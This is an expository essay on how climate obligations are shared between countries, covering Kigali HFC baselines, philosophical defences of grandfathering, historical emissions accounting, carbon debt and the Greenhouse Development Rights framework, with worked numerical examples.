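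The HCFC addition is a simple projection that part of the old coolant use would have turned into HFC use. Suppose a developed state and a Group 1 state each used 100 units of HFCs a year in their reference years, and each had an HCFC baseline of 80. The developed state's baseline is 100 plus 12, or 112. The Group 1 state's is 100 plus 52, or 152, so it can increase its use by about half before reaching its limit. Its limit first falls below 100 in 2040, four years after the developed state's limit falls to 16.8. The Group 1 state's final limit is 30.4, which is still higher than the developed state's.

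Later reference years give governments an incentive to use more before their limits are set. States adopted the amendment in October 2016, so a Group 1 government had more than three years' notice that higher use from 2020 to 2022 would earn it a higher limit. One extra unit in each of those years raises the limit by 1 unit from 2024, 0.9 from 2029, 0.7 from 2035 and 0.5 from 2040. By the end of 2044, those three extra units will have allowed 16.4 more. Group 2's reference years run until 31 December 2026. It is hard to tell whether any government has acted on this incentive, because HFC use was rising anyway. Governments can't raise the HCFC part of the formula this way, because developing countries' HCFC baselines are based on their use in 2009 and 2010.

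Reference years can also be unrepresentative by chance. Group 1's reference years began with the pandemic, which may have left some states with lower baselines than they expected. Averaging over three years only partly solves this problem. Knight similarly argues that a cold country would get too small an emissions allowance if the base year was unusually warm.

Developing countries also receive money from the Multilateral Fund, which the parties to the Montreal Protocol created in 1990 to pay the agreed extra costs of moving to substitutes, such as the cost of refitting a factory. Developed countries pay into the fund, and a committee with seven members from each group decides how to spend it. The parties agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The fund does not pay to convert capacity that companies added after a state's reference years began, so companies have one less reason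 to build more than they need.

Kigali's limits start later for developing countries, but they bind everyone. The US Senate, which had opposed any climate agreement without new limits for developing countries, approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. American chemical companies supported the amendment and had substitutes to sell, so the baselines may not explain the vote, and it is weak evidence of what states would accept where no good substitute exists.

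### Whether past use creates a right

In *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011), the philosopher Luc Bovens looks for a moral argument for grandfathering. Many people would defend it only as a way to get large emitters to sign. Bovens compares grandfathering on those grounds to making concessions to the Mafia, which may be wise but which nobody would call fair.

Bovens starts from John Locke's account of how people come to own land. Someone may fence off part of a commons if they put it to good use and leave "enough and as good" for others. Bovens applies this to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. The first steam engines used a little of that capacity and harmed nobody. The commons should have closed once any further use would begin to do harm, and early users should have kept claims in proportion to what they were already using.

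In fact, nobody restricted emissions before they passed the limit. Bovens thinks this weakens the early users' claims without destroying them. He notes that when fish stocks fell, the European Union did not divide the catch equally among all Europeans but took account of how far each country's economy depended on fishing. He accepts that developed countries have no such claim to the emissions they added after the limit had passed, and that they owe poorer countries financial help for those emissions. He does not know when the limit passed, but believes that today's inequalities had roughly taken shape by then. If it passed earlier than he believes, a Lockean could defend only a lower level of emissions.

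Bovens thinks that even harmless early use does not by itself justify a larger share later. On a crowded lake, he would let boat owners keep their licences and make newcomers buy one, because a newcomer who goes without loses little, whereas a country without emission rights may lose its means of escaping poverty. If Americans had emitted a hundred times as much per person as Indians when the limit passed, he says, fixing that ratio for the future would be "bordering on moral madness".

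To explain why a legitimate right can lapse, Bovens borrows an example from Robert Nozick in which every water hole in a desert dries up except one. The owner of the last water hole may not charge whatever he likes if he owes his position only to luck. Bovens would therefore weigh early investments against compensation for later pollution, basic needs and equality, room for poor countries to develop, and avoiding waste. He expects this to produce shares that start out unequal and steadily converge, with developed countries paying for some of the cuts elsewhere.

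Knight objects to the Lockean starting point itself. A right to take from the commons seems fair while everyone has it, but people born later find nothing left to take. Their entitlements then depend partly on what they inherit, for which they can claim no credit. Meyer and Sanklecha (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, also conclude that Bovens's argument fails, and seek a better one based on luck.

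Knight defends what he calls moderate grandfathering, in which past emissions always count for something but other considerations can outweigh them. In the strong version of the principle, only past emissions count. He argues that people who have built their lives and industries around high emissions lose more when they have to come down to a given level.

Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, imagines two equally rich countries. High emits 10 tonnes and Low emits 5, and together they must cut their emissions to 10. Equal shares would halve High's emissions and leave Low's unchanged. Knight thinks a split of about 6 for High and 4 for Low would harm people's welfare less overall. If a poor country joins them, he thinks it should get more than either, but High should still get more than Low. He suggests that High might receive 4 units out of 10 if it shared them only with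 the poor country, and that Low might receive 3 in the same position.

One could object that High chose its way of life, and most people would not give extra money to someone who deliberately developed a taste for expensive wine. Knight replies that people acquire many habits in childhood, that adults formed others before climate change became well understood in the 1990s, and that some people can only get to work by car. This reply is fair for someone already middle-aged in 1995, but it gets weaker every year. A government that approved a coal plant in 2020, for example, knew that the plant would contribute to climate change.

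Even if the reply succeeds, it supports much less than rich countries have usually wanted. In 2008 the United States emitted 18 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the United Kingdom 8.5. Knight would give Americans somewhat larger allowances than Britons in the medium term, but not nearly twice as large. He would also put basic needs first and count a country's wealth against it, so Poland would get significantly more per person than the United Kingdom, though the two emitted nearly the same amount per person.

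The philosopher Simon Caney calls grandfathering "perverse", and hardly anyone defends it as a complete rule for dividing emissions. Bovens and Knight both reject it in that form. There is still a case for giving existing users time to adjust, and its strength depends on how harmless their early use was, or on how much they would now lose by stopping. That case doesn't give them a right to expand their use or a reason to expect a fixed share forever.

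### How method choices move national shares

Researchers who turn these arguments into fair shares for real countries first have to choose what chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C to aim for, because that determines how much there is to share. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister, 2021) estimates that the world could still emit 395 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 for an even chance, but only 235 billion, or 40% less, for a two-in-three chance.

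The study by van den Berg and others divided a global budget of about 1,000 billion tonnes for 2011 to 2100, consistent with a likely chance of staying below 2°C. The United States' share ranged from 160 billion tonnes to less than minus 300 billion, depending on the rule. The high figure comes from grandfathering, which gives every country the same number of years of emissions at its rate at the time, in this case about 30. The low figure comes from Greenhouse Development Rights, which bases duties on income and past emissions. The United States could not meet a negative budget just by cutting its own emissions, so it would have to pay for cuts elsewhere or remove carbon dioxide from the air.

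Van den Berg's team also compared each rule with the cheapest way of meeting the global target, in which every country cuts emissions until cutting one more tonne costs the same everywhere. For the United States, the European Union and Japan, every rule except grandfathering gave a smaller emissions budget than the cheapest approach did. Under a uniform world carbon price with no payments between countries, these three would therefore do less than most ideas of fairness require.

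The settings within a rule also matter. The authors, who came from several countries, answered a questionnaire about which settings to use. They rarely agreed, so they used the most popular answer as the default and tested the others.

| Change of method | Effect on national budgets (billion tonnes of CO₂) |
|---|---|
| Greenhouse Development Rights: count past emissions from 1990 instead of 1850 | United States and European Union up 90–100 each, Russia up 33; China down 95, India down 35 |
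| Ability to pay: compare incomes at market exchange rates instead of by purchasing power | India up 40, China up 35; European Union down 48, United States down 35, Japan down 15 |
| Greenhouse Development Rights: calculate year by year instead of dividing one total | United States up from about −300 to −150 |

The last row shows that a technical decision can change a result as much as a moral one can. The team had no forecast of countries' relative income and responsibility after 2030. When it divided a single total, it held both constant for the rest of the century, which overstated rich countries' duties because poorer countries are likely to catch up. When it calculated year by year, it gradually shifted the formula towards one that counts only income.

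Grandfathering can also enter a calculation labelled as an approach to equity. In 2017 a study led by Yann Robiou du Pont compared national pledges with five approaches to equity, and its results suggested that the European Union's pledge was more equitable than those of India and China. Seventeen researchers replied in *Comment on cascading biases against poorer countries in Robiou du Pont* (Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues 2018). One of the five approaches was grandfathering, which the study included because many developed countries implicitly follow it. Grandfathering gave each person in the European Union four times the allowance of a person in India, and each American nine times.

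Two of the other approaches, equal shares per person and ability to pay, started from present emissions and moved only gradually to the principles they are named after. Because global emissions had to fall quickly in the meantime, these approaches allocated nearly half of the remaining carbon budget by grandfathering. The same happens in the example of A and B, where 42% of the total is allocated according to the old shares when convergence takes 20 years.

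Kartha and colleagues also complained that the study left out any approach based only on responsibility for past emissions. They argued that researchers should make moral choices visible and let societies make them. This is hard, because anyone who reports a range or an average of fair shares has already decided which rules to include. Leaving out grandfathering is a moral choice too, though on the arguments above it is much easier to defend than including it. In its Sixth Assessment Report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change mentions the charges of bias and perversity without ruling on them. The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development quotes the passage in a memo, IGSD (2023).

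Robiou du Pont's later work applies equity-based shares immediately instead of phasing them in. *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* shows that calculations that start from current emissions reward past inaction, and reward it more with each update. Suppose two identical countries each emit 50 units and have equal shares of a budget. One cuts its emissions to 30 units and the other does nothing. If researchers then recalculate from current emissions, the country that did nothing starts with 62.5% of the total.

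The study instead applies each equity principle immediately, so a country's fair share can fall far below its current emissions. The country would make up the difference largely by paying for cuts abroad. By this method, the targets of the G7 countries, Russia and China account for most of the 2030 gap between states' pledges and what the 1.5°C goal requires.

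## Counting past contributions

Most of these rules start from what a country emitted in a single year or over a short period. A country that industrialised early and has since cut its emissions can look like a small emitter on such a measure, even though the carbon dioxide from its old factories is still warming the planet. In May 1997, during the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed counting past emissions too.

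### Brazil's proposal

UNFCCC (1997), the negotiating document that contains the proposal, gives targets only to the developed states in Annex I. Together they would cut emissions to 30% below the 1990 level by 2020. Each state's share of the cut would equal its share of the group's contribution to the rise in global temperature, so a state that had caused 30% of the group's warming would make 30% of the cut. A state that exceeded its ceiling would pay $3.33 per unit of excess into a fund for climate projects in developing countries.

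Some governments instead wanted every developed state to cut emissions by the same percentage from 1990 levels. Brazil objected that this would penalise countries that had kept their emissions low before 1990, especially since further cuts cost more once an energy system is fairly clean.

Brazil's rule for spending the fund was odder. Developing countries would receive money in proportion to their contributions to warming, so a large emitter would get more than a poor country that had emitted little. This makes some sense for a fund meant mainly to cut emissions (no more than 10% could go to adapting to climate change), but it means past emissions would have increased both what a developed country owed and what a developing country received.

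The document also estimated that developing countries' annual emissions would match developed countries' in 2037, but that their contribution to warming would not catch up until 2147. The second date now looks far too late. An evaluation reported by the environmental news site edie found Brazil's original method scientifically incorrect because it overstated developed countries' contribution. Developing countries, especially China, also grew faster than Brazil's scenario assumed. In *China's emissions have now caused more global warming than EU*, Evans and Viisainen (2024) expected developing countries to account for most of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850 by about 2030.

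India Environment Portal's *A Brazilian Proposal* reports that China endorsed the idea at talks in Bonn in 1998, while the European Union, the United States, Switzerland and Australia had doubts about the data and the method for reconstructing past emissions. By then, states had agreed on Kyoto's targets without Brazil's formula and had turned the proposed fund into the Clean Development Mechanism, which let developed states earn credits by paying for emission cuts in developing ones.

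MATCH, a group of more than 40 researchers from 14 countries, continued the scientific work and concluded that it could calculate national contributions with some confidence, except for emissions from land use and forestry. In 2025 the International Court of Justice likewise held that each state's total contribution can be determined scientifically. *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ’s Climate Advisory Opinion* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that the court left others to find a workable method for dividing responsibility.

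### From tonnes to degrees

Carbon dioxide is fairly simple to account for because its effect lasts so long. A tonne emitted in 1900 and a tonne emitted in 2000 contribute about equally to today's warming, so warming is almost proportional to the total emitted. In *Revealed*, Evans and Viisainen (2023) calculated that people emitted 2,558 billion tonnes from 1850 to 2023, enough to warm the planet by 1.15°C, or about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. In *World's biggest historic polluter*, Evans (2026) reports that the United States had emitted 542 billion tonnes by the end of 2025 and China 336 billion. At the same rate, American emissions have caused about 0.24°C of warming and Chinese emissions about 0.15°C.

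A carbon budget uses the same relationship in reverse to estimate how much carbon dioxide people can emit in total while keeping a given chance of staying below a given temperature. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the budget since 1850 is roughly 2,800 billion tonnes. People had emitted half of that by about 1990 and another quarter in the next 22 years. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* gives 510 billion tonnes for 1.7°C, or about 12 years of emissions, and 1,035 billion for 2°C, or about 24 years.

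Nobody measured emissions in 1850, so researchers estimate them from records of coal, oil and gas production and sales, since each unit of fuel releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide when it burns. They estimate emissions from forests and farmland by feeding records of changing land use into models. Anyone who wanted to claim a similar debt for past AI development would first need a unit as convenient as the tonne of carbon dioxide.

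### What to count

Evans counts carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, cement and land use since 1850, within each country's present borders. On that basis the United States is responsible for 20% of the world total, China for 13% and the European Union for 12%. India's share is about 3.4%, judging from the 2023 figures.

Other choices give quite different results. *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026) compares the main datasets, which can disagree by more than 30% on the world total but largely agree on how it divides between groups of countries.

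| What counts, up to 2024 | Annex I (42 states) | Annex II (23 states) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide without land use, from 1850 | 62% | 49% |
| Carbon dioxide with land use, from 1850 | 51–54% | 38–42% |
| All greenhouse gases with land use, from 1850 | 49–51% | 36–39% |
| The same, with colonies' emissions assigned to their rulers | 55–56% | 41–44% |
| Contribution to warming, from 1850 | 46% | 34% |
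| All greenhouse gases with land use, from 1990 | 36–39% | 29–32% |
| Contribution to warming, from 1990 | 33% | 25% |

A negotiator could therefore accurately say that developed countries caused nearly two-thirds of the problem or only a third of it, depending on the measure. When Beynon informally polled colleagues and contacts, nearly all thought that the Annex II states alone had produced at least 60% of all greenhouse gases since 1850, but none of the measures in the table supports that. Much of the responsibility that developed countries don't bear falls on the nine G20 members outside Annex I, which account for 30% of all emissions. More than a hundred of the poorer and more vulnerable countries together account for only 14–16%.

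**Start year.** Suppose country A emitted 900 units before 1990 and 300 afterwards, while country B emitted 100 and then 500. If all emissions count, A is responsible for 1,200 of 1,800 units, or 67%. If counting starts in 1990, A is responsible for 300 of 800, or 37.5%. A later start year also lowers developed countries' share of actual emissions, because 40–45% of all greenhouse gas emissions have occurred since 1990, when many developed countries were cutting theirs and China and India were growing quickly.

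Starting before 1850 would make much less difference. According to Evans and Viisainen, people released about 97 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1750 and 1850, nearly all of it by clearing land. Nearly a quarter of the emissions from land came from China and another fifth from the United States.

**Land use.** The Guardian's *Historical cumulative fossil CO2 emissions since 1850* (2026) leaves out land use and gives 435 billion tonnes for the United States, 285 billion for China and 66 billion for India. If fossil fuels and cement make up 71% of the world total, as they did in the 2023 analysis, those amounts come to about 23%, 15% and 3.5%. Leaving out land use raises the American and Chinese shares, mainly because countries with a lot of deforestation then account for less of the total. Carbon Brief's *Which countries are historically responsible for climate change?*, which includes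 land use, ranks Brazil fourth and Indonesia fifth, but neither is among the Guardian's ten largest emitters. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) puts the uncertainty in land-use emissions at ±70%, compared with ±8% for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry.

The best-known official figures exclude emissions from land use. As Rajamani notes, the Court quoted the IPCC's estimate that developed countries produced 57% of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while three developing regions together produced 28% and the least developed countries produced 0.4%. Including land use would lower the developed countries' share, but the least developed countries' share would still be small.

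**Gases.** Methane is harder to add up because it lasts only about a decade in the atmosphere. The usual method counts a tonne of methane as 27–30 tonnes of carbon dioxide regardless of when it was emitted, although methane from 1900 has almost no effect on today's temperature. *National contributions to climate change due to historical emissions* (Jones et al., 2025) instead estimates how much warming each country's carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide have caused. In an earlier version of the data, which ran to 2021, the United States caused about 17% of this warming, China 12% and India 5%. Compared with counting carbon dioxide alone, including the other gases lowers the American share by about three percentage points and raises India's by one to two, partly because of methane from cattle and rice fields.

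**Colonial territories.** Standard accounts assign emissions from British India to India. Evans and Viisainen instead assigned all emissions under foreign rule to the ruling power, since it made the decisions. The combined share of the European Union and the United Kingdom rose from 14.7% to 18.7%, and the American share from 20% to 21%. India's fell by 15%, to 2.9% of the world total, which put it below the United Kingdom, and China's stayed at about 12%. Evans and Viisainen think the truth probably lies between the two approaches. Most colonial emissions came from clearing land, so the choice hardly matters when land use is excluded. Beynon and colleagues find that assigning colonial emissions to the ruling power then adds at most one percentage point to the developed countries' share.

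**Production or consumption.** Emissions from a Chinese factory can be counted against China or against the Europeans who buy its goods. When Evans and Viisainen assigned traded emissions to the buyers, on top of the colonial adjustment, China's share fell from 12.1% to 11.1% and India's from 2.9% to 2.8%. The shares of the United Kingdom and France each rose by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. But the trade data begin only in 1990. Britain exported large amounts of goods made with coal in the 19th century, so a full history of trade might well lower its share.

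China's past emissions are larger in total than the European Union's but smaller per person, because China has about three times as many people. In the 2024 analysis, past emissions per current resident came to 1,570 tonnes in the United States, 682 in the European Union and 227 in China. Evans puts the American figure at 25 times India's, which makes India's about 60 tonnes.

If past emissions are divided by today's population, a country that doubles its population halves its responsibility per person, even though it has emitted no less. The alternative is to calculate emissions per person for each year and add up the results. But then a year in which a million people emitted ten tonnes each counts as much as a year in which a hundred million people did, although the second year caused a hundred times the warming. Hannah Ritchie, in *Who has contributed most to global warming?*, concludes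 that unadjusted totals are better than either adjustment. Beynon and colleagues also prefer totals when deciding who should pay for climate finance, because a small country with high emissions per person may have contributed very little overall. Totals are the better guide to how much warming each country caused, but a poor guide to whether a country has used more than its share, because the size of that share depends on how many people it is for.

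### Carbon debt

A country has a carbon debt if it has emitted more than its fair share of a carbon budget. The size of the debt therefore depends on how that share is defined, and most researchers who calculate it assume that everyone is entitled to emit an equal amount.

Suppose A and B have equal populations and share a budget of 2,000 units for all emissions, past and future. Each is entitled to 1,000. A has emitted 1,200 and is 200 in debt. B has emitted 600 and should have 400 left, but only 200 remain in the budget. B can use its full share only if A removes 200 units from the air. Otherwise B has to give up part of its share, and A could compensate it.

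If counting starts in 1990, 1,000 units of the budget remain at that date and each country gets 500. A has since used 300 and has 200 left, while B has used all 500. With the same history, A is now entitled to all 200 remaining units.

Euan Ritchie (2026), in *Which Countries Have Exceeded Their Carbon Budgets?*, finds that the Annex II states, with about 16% of the world's people, account for 60–66% of all emissions beyond countries' fair shares. This is far more than their share of total emissions, because it counts only what each country emitted above its fair share. The proportion has fallen steadily over the past decade, and China and the Gulf states, which are in neither annex, are now among the countries furthest over their budgets.

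The University of Leeds' *Compensation for Atmospheric Appropriation* puts the rich industrialised countries' share of excess emissions higher, at 90%. It estimates that they could owe $170 trillion by 2050, or nearly $6 trillion a year, to low-emitting countries such as India and Nigeria that must now cut emissions faster than they would otherwise have had to. Sums like this depend on the temperature limit, the start year and the price researchers put on a tonne of carbon dioxide, so they are better evidence of which countries owe compensation to which others than of the amount owed.

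### Whether anyone owes for old emissions

A country may owe nothing for the warming it has caused. The law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue in *Climate Change Justice* (2010) that historical responsibility is a poor basis for a climate treaty. They say that emitters weren't negligent for most of the period, and that many of them are now dead.

Excusable ignorance is a serious objection to counting emissions from the early years. The chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from coal could warm the planet, but he thought people would benefit. The philosopher Henry Shue replies in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999) that the objection confuses responsibility with punishment. It would be wrong to punish people for harm they could not have foreseen, but we often expect them to pay for it. If a water tank bursts through no fault of its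 owner and floods the flat below, many people would still expect the owner to pay for the neighbour's carpet.

Lawyers call this liability without fault, or strict liability. It is easier to defend when people know the rule beforehand, because they can then buy insurance or avoid the activity. A mill owner in 1880 had no such warning. Shue's reply is therefore a more convincing reason for the mill owner's country to bear some of the cost than to bear all of it.

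But the mill owner and his customers are dead. One answer is that the state still exists. The political philosopher David Miller argues in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) that people who inherit the benefits of belonging to a nation also inherit responsibility for what it did. States already treat debt this way: British taxpayers were still paying off loans from the First World War in 2015. Simon Caney objects in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005) that it is unfair to make individuals pay for decisions that other people made before they were born. He would have the most advantaged people cover the costs that cannot fairly be charged to living polluters. In effect, the costs of the oldest emissions would be shared according to capability instead of contribution.

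Another answer is that the living should pay because they have benefited. Axel Gosseries, in *Historical Emissions and Free-Riding* (2004), and Edward Page, in *Give It Up for Climate Change* (2012), defend versions of this view. It avoids blaming anyone for what their great-grandparents did, but it requires a baseline, since people benefit only in comparison with some other situation. Caney points out that without industrialisation, different people would have met and had different children, so nobody alive today would have existed to be worse off. One way around this is to compare countries instead of individuals, since a country can be richer than it would have been even if its citizens would have been different people.

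Duties based on benefit would also fall on different countries than duties based on contribution. On the Guardian's list, Canada has emitted 36 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide and Ukraine 31 billion, so a duty based on contribution would be about the same for both. But Canada is much richer, and if its industrialisation explains even a modest part of the difference in wealth, Canada would owe far more than Ukraine under a duty based on benefit.

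Ukraine also shows how changed borders make past emissions harder to assign. For most of the 20th century, officials in Moscow decided how much coal Ukrainian factories would burn. Evans and Viisainen assign emissions from all the Soviet republics to Russia, which raises Russia's share of the world total by two-fifths, to 9.3%. They acknowledge that some people consider Soviet rule different from European colonialism. States have divided financial debts when borders changed. In the 1990s, for example, Russia took on the Soviet Union's foreign debt in return for its foreign assets. So changed borders make it harder to decide which state is responsible for past emissions, but they do not remove the responsibility.

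Counting only from 1990 avoids much of this. The IPCC published its first report that year, after which no government could plausibly claim ignorance. Most of the Soviet republics became independent the next year, and many of the people who have emitted since 1990 are still alive. Peter Singer writes in *One World* (2002) that forgiving even the emissions since 1990 would be too generous to rich countries, though he then sets the past aside and proposes equal per-person shares of future emissions.

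The drawback of this solution is that the first 900 of A's 1,200 units don't count against it, and A keeps whatever it built with them. A later start date also only postpones the dead-emitter objection. By the end of this century, nearly everyone who was an adult in 1990 will be dead too. Unless states inherit responsibility, or their citizens owe something for what they have gained, the debt for those people's emissions will have disappeared, while most of the warming remains.

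## Protecting a right to develop

A right to develop would limit what a climate rule may take from a state's poorest citizens. Counting past emissions can show which states owe the most, but it doesn't set that limit. Supporters of the right disagree about whether people or states hold it, and about what it entitles them to.

### People, peoples and states

The Senegalese jurist Kéba M'baye proposed a right to development in 1972, and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights first gave it legal recognition in 1981. In 1986 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on the Right to Development* by 146 votes to 1. The United States voted against it, and eight states abstained, including Britain, Japan and West Germany. The declaration does not bind states. The international lawyer Surya Subedi explains in *Declaration on the Right to Development* that governments and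 scholars still dispute what the right requires.

Under Article 1, the right belongs to "every human person and all peoples". The preamble describes equal opportunity for development as a prerogative of nations as well as of individuals, and Article 2 gives states both a right and a duty to make development policies that improve everyone's well-being. Subedi considers individuals the main holders of the right and the state the main party with duties to them, but he thinks the text can also support claims by one state against another.

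Suppose a climate treaty costs a poor state $1 billion. Its government could raise the money by taking $10 million from each of a hundred very rich families, or $100 from each of ten million farmers. If the state holds the right to develop, it can object to the treaty in both cases. If the farmers hold the right, they have a complaint only in the second case, and part of it is against their own government.

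The 1992 climate Convention tends to treat the right to develop as belonging to states. Under Article 3.4, the parties "have a right to, and should, promote sustainable development". This protects a government's freedom to pursue development, which is weaker than a right to attain it, and does not by itself oblige anyone else to pay. The Rio Declaration of the same year includes a right to development, but the United States recorded its opposition.

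### Subsistence and luxury emissions

In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain attacked a ranking by the World Resources Institute, an American research group, that placed India and China among the five largest contributors to global warming. Oceans and forests absorb much of what people emit. The institute had in effect credited each country with a share of this absorption in proportion to its emissions, so the largest polluters got the largest credits. Agarwal and Narain instead gave each country a share in proportion to its population.

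Suppose a rich country with 20 people emits 80 units, a poor country with 80 people emits 20, and nature absorbs 50 of the 100. The institute's method halves both countries' emissions, to 40 and 10. Agarwal and Narain's method entitles the poor country to 40 units of absorption. The country emits only half of that, so it adds nothing to the problem, while the rich country is 70 units over its share.

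They also objected to treating methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field like carbon dioxide from an American car. Henry Shue developed this distinction in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), where he argued against proposals to cut whichever emissions were cheapest to cut. If paying a farmer to stop growing rice costs $5 a tonne and getting a driver into a smaller car costs $50, a least-cost rule starts with the farmer. But the farmer's price is low largely because the farmer is poor. Shue held that it is unfair to make some people give up necessities so that others can keep luxuries, even when this lowers the total cost.

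Growing rice meets a basic need and flying in a private jet is a luxury, but the emissions of a power station that supplies both a clinic and a casino are much harder to classify. A treaty would need a more practical test. The best-known attempt uses people's incomes instead of the purpose of each tonne they emit.

### From a threshold to a national bill

Researchers at EcoEquity, an activist think tank, and the Stockholm Environment Institute designed Greenhouse Development Rights to share the cost of a programme that would keep warming below 2°C. In the second edition of *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (2008), Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues calculate each country's share of the cost in five steps.

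1. **Set a development threshold**, an income below which a person's income and emissions create no duty to pay. They use $7,500 a year in 2005 US dollars, adjusted for what money buys in each country (purchasing power parity).
2. **Measure capacity.** For each person above the threshold, count only the income above it, then add up the results for the country.
3. **Measure responsibility.** Take the country's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since 1990 and leave out those from consumption below the threshold.
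4. **Combine the two.** A country's Responsibility and Capacity Index (RCI) is *a* × its share of world responsibility + *b* × its share of world capacity, where *a* and *b* add up to 1. The authors set both at 0.5.
5. **Calculate the bill.** Multiply the RCI by the total cost of the programme.

The threshold is based on work by the economist Lant Pritchett, who estimated that the worst effects of poverty, such as high infant mortality and children missing primary school, become uncommon at an income of about $16 a day. That is about $6,000 a year. The authors added a quarter to put the threshold somewhat above poverty, at $7,500 in 2005 dollars, which is more than $12,000 today at American inflation rates. They expected about 31% of the world's people to be above it in 2010, including 97% of people in high-income countries and just over 1% in low-income ones.

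They concede that 25% is somewhat arbitrary, and that income leaves out much of what makes a decent life, such as political freedom and physical security. They use income because it tracks health and schooling closely in poorer countries and roughly indicates how much people emit.

Suppose country A has 10 people who each earn $30,000. Country B has 90 people, of whom 9 earn $30,000 and 81 earn $3,000. B's average income is $5,700.

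| Measure of capacity | A | B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All income | $300,000 | $513,000 | 63% |
| Income above $7,500, using national averages | $225,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Income above $7,500, person by person | $225,000 | $202,500 | 47% |

The first measure counts the small incomes of B's poor toward B's share of the burden. The second exempts B's nine rich people because they live among poor ones, which Baer and colleagues call "hiding behind the poor". The third, which they use, counts those nine the same way as the ten in A.

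The responsibility measure assumes that emissions within a country are proportional to income, so it counts three-quarters of A's emissions and 39% of B's, matching the shares of their income above the threshold. If incomes have not changed since 1990 and the two countries have emitted 400 and 253 units, the countable amounts are 300 and 100, which gives A 75% of the total. With capacity and responsibility weighted equally, A's index is the average of 52.6% and 75%, or about 64%, and B's is about 36%.

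If the programme costs $10,000, A owes $6,382 and B owes $3,618. That is $638 for each person above the threshold in A and $402 for each in B. These people earn the same, so the whole difference comes from past emissions. The book shows a similar gap between real countries. If global costs were 1% of world output, an American earning $60,000 in 2020 would pay $921, and a Swede with the same income would pay $414.

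B's 81 poor people do not increase the amount B owes, but B's government could still collect the money from them, at about $45 each. Baer and colleagues say this would violate the spirit of the method, but admit that a treaty could not prevent it. The method calculates a state's duty from its people's rights, but relies on the state to respect those rights.

B could also reduce its bill by sharing its income more equally. If all 90 people earned $5,700, B would owe nothing and A would owe the full $10,000. A might reasonably complain, since the two countries' combined income would be the same as before. But everyone in B would then be below the threshold, so no one there could pay without falling further below it.

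### What the method would have charged

The authors applied these steps to projections of income and emissions that the International Energy Agency had published in 2007.

| | Share of world population, 2010 | Capacity, 2010 | Responsibility, 2010 | RCI, 2010 | RCI, 2020 | RCI, 2030 | Bill for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5% | 29.7% | 36.4% | 33.1% | 29.1% | 25.5% | $275 billion |
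| European Union (27 states) | 7.3% | 28.8% | 22.6% | 25.7% | 22.9% | 19.6% | $216 billion |
| China | 19.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 15.2% | $98 billion |
| India | 17.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.3% | $11 billion |

The bills assume that the programme costs 1% of world output, or $944 billion in 2020. They come to about 1.5% of national income for the United States, 1.1% for the European Union, 0.7% for China and 0.2% for India. Each bill would double if the programme cost 2% of world output.

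China's share nearly triples in 20 years without anyone having to reclassify it, which avoids the main weakness of the Convention's annexes. In 2010 the average bill per person above the threshold would have been $933 in Singapore, which is outside Annex I, and $88 in Ukraine, an Annex I country.

India still bears a small share of the burden, which rises as more Indians cross the threshold. About 6% of Indians were above it, roughly as many people as in Britain or France, but their combined income above the threshold was less than a sixth of the British or French figure.

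These figures depend heavily on income data. The first edition, *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World* (Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha, 2007), used a threshold of $9,000 and gave China 7% of the bill. Lowering the threshold to $7,500 should have raised China's share, but the share fell to 5.5%, probably mainly because the World Bank had meanwhile found that earlier figures greatly overstated incomes in developing countries.

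The same index can set emission targets. A country's target is its projected emissions minus its share of the total cut the world needs. For 2020, projected American emissions were about 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the United States' share of the cuts was 4 billion. Even with very fast cuts at home, it would have had to pay for nearly half of its share in other countries. By 2030, its share would exceed its total emissions. This is how the method produced the negative American carbon budget in the study by van den Berg and others.

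China would have cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes at its own expense, and richer countries would have paid for almost as much again inside China. A country with a low bill would therefore not be free to keep burning coal. Emissions in poor countries would also have to fall well below their projected level, but other countries would pay for most of the cuts.

These targets bring back the problem of inflated projections. If B raised its projected emissions by 30 units, the total cut would grow by 30, but B would have to make only 11 of those cuts. Its allowance would therefore rise by 19 and A's would fall by 19. The authors expect such gaming but argue that governments already do it, and that publishing each projection would at least let others challenge it.

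The method has since become the basis of the Climate Equity Reference Calculator, an online tool that lets users choose settings and see what every country would owe. The project's website, Greenhouse Development Rights, says the tool is not meant to produce a single correct set of national duties, and that some settings may not fit the Convention's principles. A government can look for the settings that suit it best, but it must also accept what those settings imply for every other country.

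The website also describes the right differently. In the book, the right belongs to people rather than countries, but on the website it is "the right of all countries" to give their citizens living standards equivalent to those available anywhere else. This is a much larger claim than a right to reach $7,500. If the threshold in the example were raised to $30,000 to reflect this claim, neither A nor B would have any capacity, and nobody would be left to pay. The argument for exempting people who lack necessities is strong, but it does not justify exempting everyone poorer than the average American.

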